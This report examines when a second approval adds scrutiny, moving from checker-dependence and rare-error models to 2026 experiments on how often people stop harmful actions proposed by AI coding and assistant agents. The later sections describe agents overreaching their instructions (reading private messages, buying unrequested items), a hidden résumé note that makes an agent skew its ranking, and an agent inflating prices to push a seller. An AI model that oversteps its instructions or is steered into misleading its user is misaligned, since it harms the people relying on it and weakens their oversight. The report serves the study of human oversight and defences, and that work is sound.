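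In March 2026, Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of its shopping site's technology, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The requirement followed an outage of nearly six hours that month, during which customers could not complete purchases. A briefing note obtained by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

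*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Amazon called its review of the site's reliability "part of normal business". According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. The briefing note and the public response therefore differ on how much AI contributed, and outsiders can't examine the incidents to settle the question.

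If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer might still have helped by recognising the bad information, but only if the engineer who made the change had explained the reasoning behind it as well as showing the code. The rule also depends on knowing which changes involved AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, that would have been about nine in ten by April 2026, so a rule based on AI use would hardly have reduced the number of changes needing review. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that Amazon was asking for this extra review with fewer people.

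## When does a second check add scrutiny, and when does it become a formality?

A second check adds scrutiny when the second person can notice what the first one missed and expects looking to be worth the effort. It tends to become a formality when both people rely on the same faulty information, when the proposer is nearly always right, or when wrong proposals are very rare. Adding approvers solves none of these problems and blocks more sound proposals. Economists, engineers and psychologists have studied these effects separately, and their formulas and experiments help explain why Citibank's second and third approvers, and most of the second nurses in Sydney, seem to have added so little.

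### What a second consent costs

Suppose a screener passes 90 per cent of sound proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways of combining such screeners. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if both screeners pass it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a proposal that one screener rejects can still go to the other.

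If two screeners judge independently and each passes a proposal with probability p, the proposal goes ahead with probability p² in a hierarchy, where both must pass it, and 1 − (1 − p)² in a polyarchy, where one pass is enough. If p is 0.9 for a sound proposal, it goes ahead with probability 0.9² = 0.81 in a hierarchy and 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 in a polyarchy. If p is 0.2 for a bad proposal, the probabilities are 0.2² = 0.04 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

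The table applies these rates to 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, and adds a rule that requires any two approvals out of three.

| Rule | Sound proposals that go ahead (of 900) | Bad proposals that go ahead (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 810 | 20 |
| Both of two screeners | 729 | 4 |
| Either of two screeners | 891 | 36 |
| Any two of three screeners | 875 | 10 |

Requiring both screeners to approve stops 16 more bad proposals than a single screener would, but also 81 more sound ones. The second approval is therefore worthwhile only if a bad proposal that gets through costs more than about five times what a sound one would have earned. If only 10 proposals in 1,000 were bad, the second approval would stop fewer than 2 bad proposals and 89 sound ones, and a bad proposal would have to cost more than about 56 times what a sound one would have earned.

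The harm from rejecting a sound proposal depends on what happens next. A bank's checker returns a rejected payment to the maker, who can enter it again, so a false alarm usually only delays the payment. A lender that turns away a sound borrower may lose the business for good. The two-of-three rule produces fewer wrong rejections and fewer wrong approvals than one screener, but a proposal can need three reviews.

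An organisation can also end up with an "either" rule by accident. Suppose several managers share a queue of payments, and a clerk can resubmit a refused payment in the hope that a different manager opens it. At these rates, a bad payment gets through 20 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 36 per cent within two and 49 per cent within three. Every payment that went out would still have a manager's approval on record.

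The arithmetic assumes that the screeners judge independently and each keep the same standards whatever the rule. Sah and Stiglitz recognised that an organisation's structure also affects the mistakes people make within it. The Swiss loan officers, for example, proposed higher ratings when they expected a review.

### When the second checker repeats the first one's mistake

Two nurses reading the same confusing label, or two managers who both misunderstand a payment screen, do not judge independently. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann allowed for this when estimating how often staff at nuclear power plants would make dangerous mistakes. Their method, given in the final 1983 version of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, adjusts the chance of failing at a second task after a failure at the first, using five levels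 of dependence from zero to complete.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five of the handbook's formulas are versions of one. Applied to checking, it is:

Second checker's miss rate after the first has missed = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the rate at which the second checker would miss errors if the two checks were independent, and d is the degree of dependence between them, from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is that the second checker is certain to repeat the failure in a share d of cases and has a fresh chance to catch the error in the rest.

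| Level of dependence | d | Handbook formula | Second miss rate if k = 0.1 | Second miss rate if k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each checker misses one error in ten, two independent checkers together miss 1 error in 100. They miss 5.5 in 100 if the second check is highly dependent on the first, and 10 in 100 if it is completely dependent, which is no better than one person.

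Dependence weakens a second check most when the checkers are good. Two independent checkers who each miss 1 error in 1,000 would together miss one in a million, but even low dependence raises that to about 51 in a million. The second checker's miss rate on errors the first one missed can't fall below d, so a second check can reduce errors by a factor of at most 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence. A more skilled second checker can't get past that limit if both checkers still rely on the same faulty source.

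Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion to the handbook, say there are no fixed rules for choosing the level of dependence, so analysts must use judgement. They tell analysts to decide first whether the tasks are completely independent or completely dependent. If neither applies, the analyst picks low dependence when the tasks are close to independent, high when they are close to completely dependent, and moderate when unsure.

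One of their examples involves four similar switches for emergency cooling valves. The switches have matching positions on the control panels and appear together in the written procedure, so Bell and Swain assume that an operator who forgets one will forget all four. The operator does not remember each switch separately. Two approvers who read the same summary on the same screen may likewise miss the same error.

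Two people can also divide a task in a way that produces as many errors as one person working alone. Suppose an operator misreads a dial 3 times in 1,000 and writes the number down wrongly once in 1,000. If one person reads the dial aloud and another writes without checking, about 4 entries in 1,000 will be wrong, the same as if one person had done both. If the two instead work independently, each reading the dial and recording the number on a separate sheet, and someone compares the sheets without error, the chance that both are wrong is about 16 in a million.

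The handbook also estimates how often a checker will fail to notice someone else's error:

- 0.2 for a routine check without written material, and 0.1 with it
- 0.05 for a special, one-off check when something has alerted the checker
- 0.01 for a check that requires active participation, such as taking a measurement
- 0.5 for a routine check by a partner in a two-person team, or by a second checker after the first
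- 0.001 for checking equipment when the checker's own safety depends on it

The handbook allows for each figure to be about five times too high or too low, and it gives no credit for a third checker on a routine task. The 0.5 for a second checker amounts to assuming high dependence. The figures also suggest that the type of check matters a great deal, since someone who takes a measurement misses a tenth as many errors as someone who reads through a form.

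None of the figures should carry much weight by itself. Bell and Swain acknowledge a "dearth of actuarial data" on human error, and most of the handbook's estimates come from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. The estimates also cover only honest mistakes, not collusion between maker and checker or intruders using stolen logins, as at Bangladesh Bank.

The values of d are weaker still. According to Yang and Park, the handbook's authors set them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park rearranged the formula so that experiments can supply the value:

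d = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

Here w is the number of trials in which the first task failed, and m is the number in which both tasks failed. The researchers applied the formula to student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates of d ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across eight pairs of steps, so no single level fit them all. Dependence was lower when the two steps used different parts of the display.

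Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and it has several weaknesses. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures. The same student did both steps, so the data do not show how one person checks another. The researchers set k, the basic error rate, at 0.001, although the students failed some steps in a quarter or a third of trials. If the true rate was higher, some of the apparent dependence was ordinary error. For the pair with the lowest estimate, raising k to 0.1 would cut d, the estimated dependence, from 20 to 11 per cent.

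In the 2026 trial by Westbrook's team, nurses working alone missed about 34 per cent of planted errors and independent pairs missed about 22 per cent. If the first nurse in a pair was as accurate as a nurse working alone, the second missed about 66 per cent of the errors that got past the first. The same formula then gives a d of about 0.49, almost exactly the handbook's value for high dependence, even though the nurses did not share their results. The formula can't separate the effect of shared causes, such as a confusing label, from that of reduced effort.

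In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model of dependence that draws on behavioural and cognitive science. Analysts identify how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action and which kinds of mental error it makes more likely, rather than starting with a level of dependence. An organisation can then fix specific problems, such as a misleading screen that both checkers use.

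### Why approvers look less closely at a good proposer

An approver who could catch an error might still decide that looking isn't worth the effort. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who signs whatever a subordinate suggests has only formal authority.

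Their model has a principal, who corresponds to the approver, and an agent, who corresponds to the proposer. The two choose among several projects whose value neither knows at first. Five symbols describe the approver's problem:

- B is the approver's gain if her preferred project goes ahead.
- α is the share of that gain she can expect from the proposer's preferred project. In the simplest case, it is the probability that both prefer the same one.
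- e is the probability that the proposer finds out what the projects are worth and suggests one.
- E is the probability that the approver finds out for herself. She can raise it by making more effort.
- g(E) is the cost of that effort to her, which rises more and more steeply as E increases.

With probability E, the approver is informed and gets B. With probability 1 − E, she is uninformed and accepts whatever the proposer suggests, which gives her αB if there is a suggestion. Her expected payoff is:

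EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

A small increase in E gains her B, loses her the αeB she would have received anyway, and costs her g′(E), the extra cost of that bit of effort. She stops where the gain equals the cost:

B(1 − αe) = g′(E)

Suppose B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2, so that g′(E) = E. The approver's best effort is then 1 − αe. If the proposer shares her preferences half the time (α = 0.5) and is informed 40 per cent of the time (e = 0.4), she chooses E = 0.8. If both figures are 0.9, she chooses E = 0.19. She checks less when the proposer is more reliable, and her choice is sensible in both cases.

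This version assumes that the two people investigate at the same time. Under maker-checker, the approver usually starts after the proposal arrives. She already knows a proposal exists, so e drops out of the condition, leaving B(1 − α) = g′(E), and her best effort in the example is 1 − α. Her effort still falls as the proposer becomes more trustworthy, from 0.5 when α is 0.5 to 0.1 when α is 0.9.

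The next table uses this second version and counts a proposal as unwanted if the approver would have preferred a different project. Aghion and Tirole were writing about conflicting interests, but the arithmetic is the same if the proposer is honest and α is the share of proposals that are right.

| Share of proposals the approver would want (α) | Approver's effort (E) | Unwanted proposals per 1,000 | Unwanted proposals approved | Miss rate |
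|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 99% |

As the proposer improves from 0.2 to 0.5, more unwanted proposals get approved, because the approver's attention falls faster than the proposals improve. After that, fewer get approved, but only because the proposer makes fewer of them. By the last row, the approver stops almost none of them. An organisation that counted only the errors that were approved would see progress, even though its approval step had nearly stopped working.

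Raising the approver's stakes restores some of her attention. In the basic model, the wrong project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. If an unwanted project instead left her 4 worse off than doing nothing, her optimal effort at α = 0.9 would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. This works only if she bears the loss herself, and an employee who approves the company's payments usually doesn't.

Aghion and Tirole also show that overload has the opposite effect. A manager with too many decisions finds each one harder to investigate, and she "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". In their example, she puts in half as much effort when effort becomes twice as burdensome. They point out that urgency works similarly: company directors who wait for the annual report, or outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the thesis, usually have to rubber-stamp the document because they have no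 time left to investigate.

The same model gives some support for light supervision. A subordinate who expects the manager to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so close supervision discourages initiative. Aghion and Tirole make an exception for acts that everyone knows are wrong, such as embezzlement, where they expect more checking to improve behaviour. Banks' controls against theft fit this exception, whereas reviewing a loan officer's proposal or a programmer's design is closer to their main case.

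They present all this as theory and leave the testing to later research. Experiments on shared and automated work support parts of it.

### Two approvers, or a person and a machine

The model can be extended to two approvers, either of whom can stop a proposal. When α is 0.5, a lone approver chooses an effort of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of finding a problem. With two approvers, each knows that the other may find the problem anyway. If each bears half the loss, both choose an effort of 0.2, and the chance that at least one finds the problem falls to 36 per cent. If each bears the full loss, both choose one-third, and the chance rises only to 56 per cent.

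Karau and Williams's *Social Loafing* (1993), a meta-analysis of 78 studies, found that people generally put less effort into a group task than into the same task alone. The effect was smaller when people expected someone to evaluate their own contribution. This suggests recording what each approver found, since a list of names doesn't show who did the work.

A machine partner can also have this effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards. Of the five defects the robot had missed, people working alone found an average of 4.2, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so those working after the robot seem to have paid less attention. The study was small and the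 task lasted only one session.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence. People may accept wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

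*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a more recent review of 35 studies, links the bias to several factors, including how hard the advice is to verify and how much the user knows about AI. Putting more effort into verifying the advice reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations. This fits the model, in which attention depends partly on how much effort checking takes.

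### What happens when errors are rare

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the approver calculates how often the proposer is wrong. Experiments on visual search suggest that people adjust to the frequency of errors without calculating it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed volunteers pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects and asked whether each contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when 1 in 10 did, and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did.

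People also spent less time on each picture when tools were rare. Wolfe told the Association for Psychological Science that people often miss things they don't find often.

Later research identifies two changes. Searchers give up sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before saying that something is there. The second change can be reasonable, as a payment example shows. Suppose an unfamiliar account number appears on 80 per cent of bad payments and 5 per cent of sound ones. The chance that a payment with this warning sign is bad depends heavily on how common bad payments are:

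| Bad payments among all payments | Chance that a payment with the warning sign is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

At the lowest rate, an approver who investigates every warning sign will look into more than 60 payments for each bad one. Someone in that job might understandably start approving flagged payments without investigating them, even though the few bad ones may be the most expensive events of the year.

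Some psychologists have questioned how general the effect is. In one set of experiments, people often answered too quickly and then realized they had missed a target, and they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But in later work with more complex pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves, which suggests that haste is not the whole explanation and that an "undo" button would not be enough to solve the problem.

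The effect also appears among professionals. Wolfe and other researchers found it in newly trained airport screeners, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found it in radiologists. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so that half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent of the same cancers.

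The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014), used data from a mobile phone game in which players search luggage for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players found those only 27 per cent of the time, but found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Each tenfold increase in an item's frequency raised the detection rate by roughly the same amount.

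These players were not trained screeners, and they may have missed some rare items because they had barely learned what those items looked like. Real approvers would have the same problem, since few of them have ever seen a forged invoice. But a payment screen has a few fields in fixed places, so an approver who reads them all can't overlook one the way a screener can overlook a knife in a cluttered picture. The experiments are a closer match for a reviewer scanning a long code change, where the flaw could be on any line.

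### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons or bombs, so software known as threat image projection occasionally adds an image of one to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the item were real. The system then reveals that it was a test and records whether the screener caught it.

The planted items mean that screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback, which they almost never get when they miss a real threat. The airport can also measure each screener's miss rate, because it knows how many test items there were. The Association for Psychological Science reports that brief retraining may also help. In Wolfe's laboratory, people who first saw a short run of pictures with many targets and feedback searched better when targets became rare again. The usual drawback is more false alarms, because people who expect more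 threats also see more threats that aren't there.

A company could do the same with payments. Suppose 1 real payment in 1,000 is bad and the company mixes 20 test payments into every 1,000 real ones. If the tests carry the same warning sign as bad payments, at the same rate, an approver who investigates a payment with that sign would find a bad or test payment about 25 per cent of the time, up from 1.6 per cent without the tests. The software must not release a test payment even if the approver passes it.

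Planted errors show only whether approvers catch the kinds of mistakes that were planted. *The ultra-rare-item effect* suggests that practice at spotting wrong amounts may do little to help approvers spot forged bank details, because players' success at finding an item depended on how often that item appeared. Approvers may also learn to recognise tests. If every test payment is to an invented supplier, they can catch them all by checking only whether the supplier exists.

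Small tests can also overstate an approver's reliability. An approver who catches all 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10 per cent, since a person with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 30.

### Conditions that an organisation can test

An organisation that wants to know whether its own second check adds scrutiny can turn these mechanisms into conditions and test each one:

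- **The second person's judgement does not depend on the first person's answer.** Show some checkers a proposal with a planted error, ask others to work out the answer from the original documents, and compare how many errors each group misses.
- **The second person has evidence that the first person's mistake did not affect.** Plant an error in a document that the maker relies on, such as a test invoice, and see whether the checker's other sources reveal it.
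- **Errors that get past the first check do not usually get past the second.** Have both people review the same planted errors, count how many the first missed and how many both missed, and use Yang and Park's formula to estimate d.
- **Attention does not collapse when the proposer has a good record.** Plant identical errors in proposals from a trusted proposer and from a new one.
- **A second approver does not make each of them less careful.** Compare one approver's miss rate when deciding alone and when somebody else will also review the proposal.
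- **Approvers have enough time.** Compare miss rates in busy and quiet hours, and look for approvals that took less time than reading the proposal would.
- **Approvers catch the rare and expensive errors as well as the common ones.** Report the miss rate for each type of planted error separately, since a good average can hide a type that nobody catches.
- **A refusal stops the proposal.** Search the log for proposals that one person refused and another approved without any change.
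- **Sound proposals still get through.** Have someone re-examine a random sample of refusals and estimate the false alarm rate, because an approver who refuses everything would pass every other test on this list.

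## How often do people stop a harmful action proposed by an AI agent?

In an experiment from August 2026, people refused 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, each a single dangerous command inserted into a coding session. In another from the same month, people supervised an assistant that overstepped its instructions in seven of 18 actions, and they refused 59.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions. Neither experiment put participants' own files or money at risk, so the rate in real use is still unknown.

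### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It normally asked permission for many of these actions until August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. In auto mode a classifier, software that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, does most of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment that compares the classifier with people.

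Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent, which is a miss rate of 86.4 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

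| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 harmful commands it missed, about 5 per cent. At their average rate they would have caught about 16, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

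Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and habit are plausible reasons, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, because they would reach 50 prompts sooner. Even early on, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so session length explains only part of the failure.

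The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was justifying a product change, chose the dangerous commands itself and does not list them. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told a conference audience the month before that almost everyone at the company already used auto mode. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own database is at stake, although that programmer may be rushing to meet a deadline.

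Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side. The nearest figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one blocked action, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because if 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99.9 per cent.

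To combine the two results, suppose again that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that users are as watchful as the testers. Users would then refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts but have only about a 14 per cent chance of refusing the harmful one. Nearly all the prompts they refused would be harmless, such as a request to run a command that was safe but not what they wanted.

Users reject 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent describes how it intends to do a task before starting. This suggests that people engage with proposals that are worth having an opinion about. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, because they may simply prefer another design. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the approver and the proposer agree less often about plans, so reading one is more likely to be useful. The 39 per cent rejection rate therefore doesn't show that the same users would notice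 a dangerous step inside a plan.

The 97 per cent figure also excludes prompts that people have switched off. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear (a few reports involved both). One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Like counts of the medication errors that pharmacists intercept, these reports are one-sided, because people don't file a report when a prompt prevents the damage.

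Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the severity, and the sample includes only users who had agreed to share data. Users chose their own mode, so people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

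Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because examining one important change is different from answering a fiftieth prompt as a tester.

### Seven oversteps in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

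Yan compared three arrangements:

- **A prompt for every action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Review by a model.** An AI model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **Rules set in advance.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

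People who saw a prompt for every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, but also refused about 6 per cent of the necessary actions. The share of overreach blocked was 53.9 per cent when a model reviewed actions first and 39.6 per cent when people used their own rules.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared:

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Review by a model | Own rules, set to "ask" |
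|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
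| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The call to the airport lowers the blocking rate considerably. Without it, people who were prompted for every action blocked 68 per cent of the overreach. Most of them probably saw no harm in the call. Yan counted an action as overreach if the user's original request did not cover it, but a user who would like a lounge pass can authorise one when the prompt appears. Some people recorded as missing overreach had therefore changed their minds about what they wanted.

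The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. The 35 participants in that group set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Altogether they faced 245 overreach actions:

- "Ask" rules produced 199 prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.
- "Never" rules blocked 31 actions.
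- "Allow" rules let 15 through.

When prompted, these participants approved actions more often than the other groups did. This may be partly because the people most opposed to an action had already chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60 per cent of the overreach in this group went ahead by one route or another, compared with 40 per cent among people who had a prompt for every action. Another possibility, which can't be tested with Yan's data, is that people who had asked the assistant to check with them felt reassured when it did.

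Participants also approved some actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether an assistant should be able to take such actions on its own, always ask first, or never take them. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" about an overreach action later received a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, although the groups differed greatly in what they let through.

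The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. The group with a prompt for every action averaged 142 seconds in total on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote its own rules, which weakens the randomisation, but the result was similar among the earlier recruits. The gap between rules and a prompt for every action is statistically reliable, but the gap between rules and model review is less certain after correction for multiple comparisons.

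### Why the two rates are so far apart

It is odd that people stopped more of the milder actions. An unwanted $12 insurance policy is a nuisance, whereas Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous. The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants with a prompt for every action |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Coding | Supervising the assistant |
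| Bad proposals | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain-language description with the data, recipient or amount |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Rarity probably explains part of the difference, since people searching luggage images also miss far more targets when targets are rare. But Yan's results suggest that making bad proposals common helps only up to a point. When a model filtered the prompts, 7 in 10 that participants saw were overreach, yet these participants blocked no more than people who saw all 18 actions.

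The task people are given may matter more. Anthropic's testers had code to produce, and the prompts interrupted them. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which the players' only task was to spot dangerous commands. Over 40,000 plays, people missed one threat in three, which is much closer to Yan's result than to Anthropic's. The players chose to take part, and some of the threats were debatable. For example, reading a settings file called .zshrc exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there. Still, the result fits the code-review experiments, in which reviewers found far more flaws when told to look for security problems.

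**Wording** is the third difference. An approver who reads "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" can see what will be lost, but one who is shown a command may first have to work out what it does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests the effect of the display directly by showing each of 80 reviewers one of four versions of the approval screen.

Refusing may also have been more disruptive for the programmers. Turning down a lounge pass did not hold up the rest of Yan's simulated day, while a programmer who refuses a command may have to find another way to finish the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

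Comparing the two experiments can't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap. A programmer who answers prompts mid-task is more like Anthropic's testers. An employee whose job is to review a short list of an agent's proposed payments is closer to Yan's participants, though a real list would contain far fewer bad entries.

### When the agent misleads the person

An attacker who controls what an agent reads can make it mislead its user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent inflated the price of one travel option to push a preferred seller.

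Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The study therefore measures noticing and not refusing, and the participants had no permission prompt to answer. The rate depended on the warning they received:

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside each of the agent's answers | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

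Only 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack, apparently in the group that saw just the opening notice. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing, and every task contained an attack, so the results can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the rate from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task and from 6.3 to 40 per cent in a cover letter task. In the email and travel tasks, where participants had more details to compare, the rate reached only 15 per cent. Interrupting people seems of limited use if they can't quickly check whether the warning is justified.

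People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". This resembles what Sagan calls overcompensation, in which a safeguard makes people less careful.

The paper's numbers need some caution because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks rather than participants, because 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed at least one attack. Li and colleagues emphasise that technical professionals did worse than other users, but with only an opening notice the rates were 6.8 and 9.6 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

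In the same study, people who said beforehand that they often double-check an AI's work noticed 8.3 per cent of the attacks, and people who said they rarely do noticed 8.2 per cent. Surveys that ask people how carefully they oversee AI may therefore be a poor guide to how many attacks they would notice.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

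- 47.7 per cent read requests carefully
- 33.6 per cent skim them
- 20.6 per cent approve by default
- 33.6 per cent have become less careful over time
- 76.6 per cent look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges

That last figure contrasts sharply with the 86 per cent of testers who approved a dangerous command. Practitioners with real files to lose may well be more careful than the testers, but the survey records what respondents believe about themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 AI users, found that users are often unaware of their lapses in oversight, and a questionnaire can't detect lapses that respondents didn't notice.

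The interviews show more clearly how attention fades. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third said that with three hours to deliver, they would skip the reading, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent for Claude Code. Anthropic's newer figure of 97 per cent would mean that refusals had fallen by more than half, though the two rates may cover different users and kinds of prompt.

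About half of practitioners set limits before the agent starts, and about half check the result when it has finished. When asked what makes them more willing to grant a request, 82.2 per cent mentioned working in an isolated environment. Some approvals that look careless may therefore come from people who have already limited the damage an agent can do.

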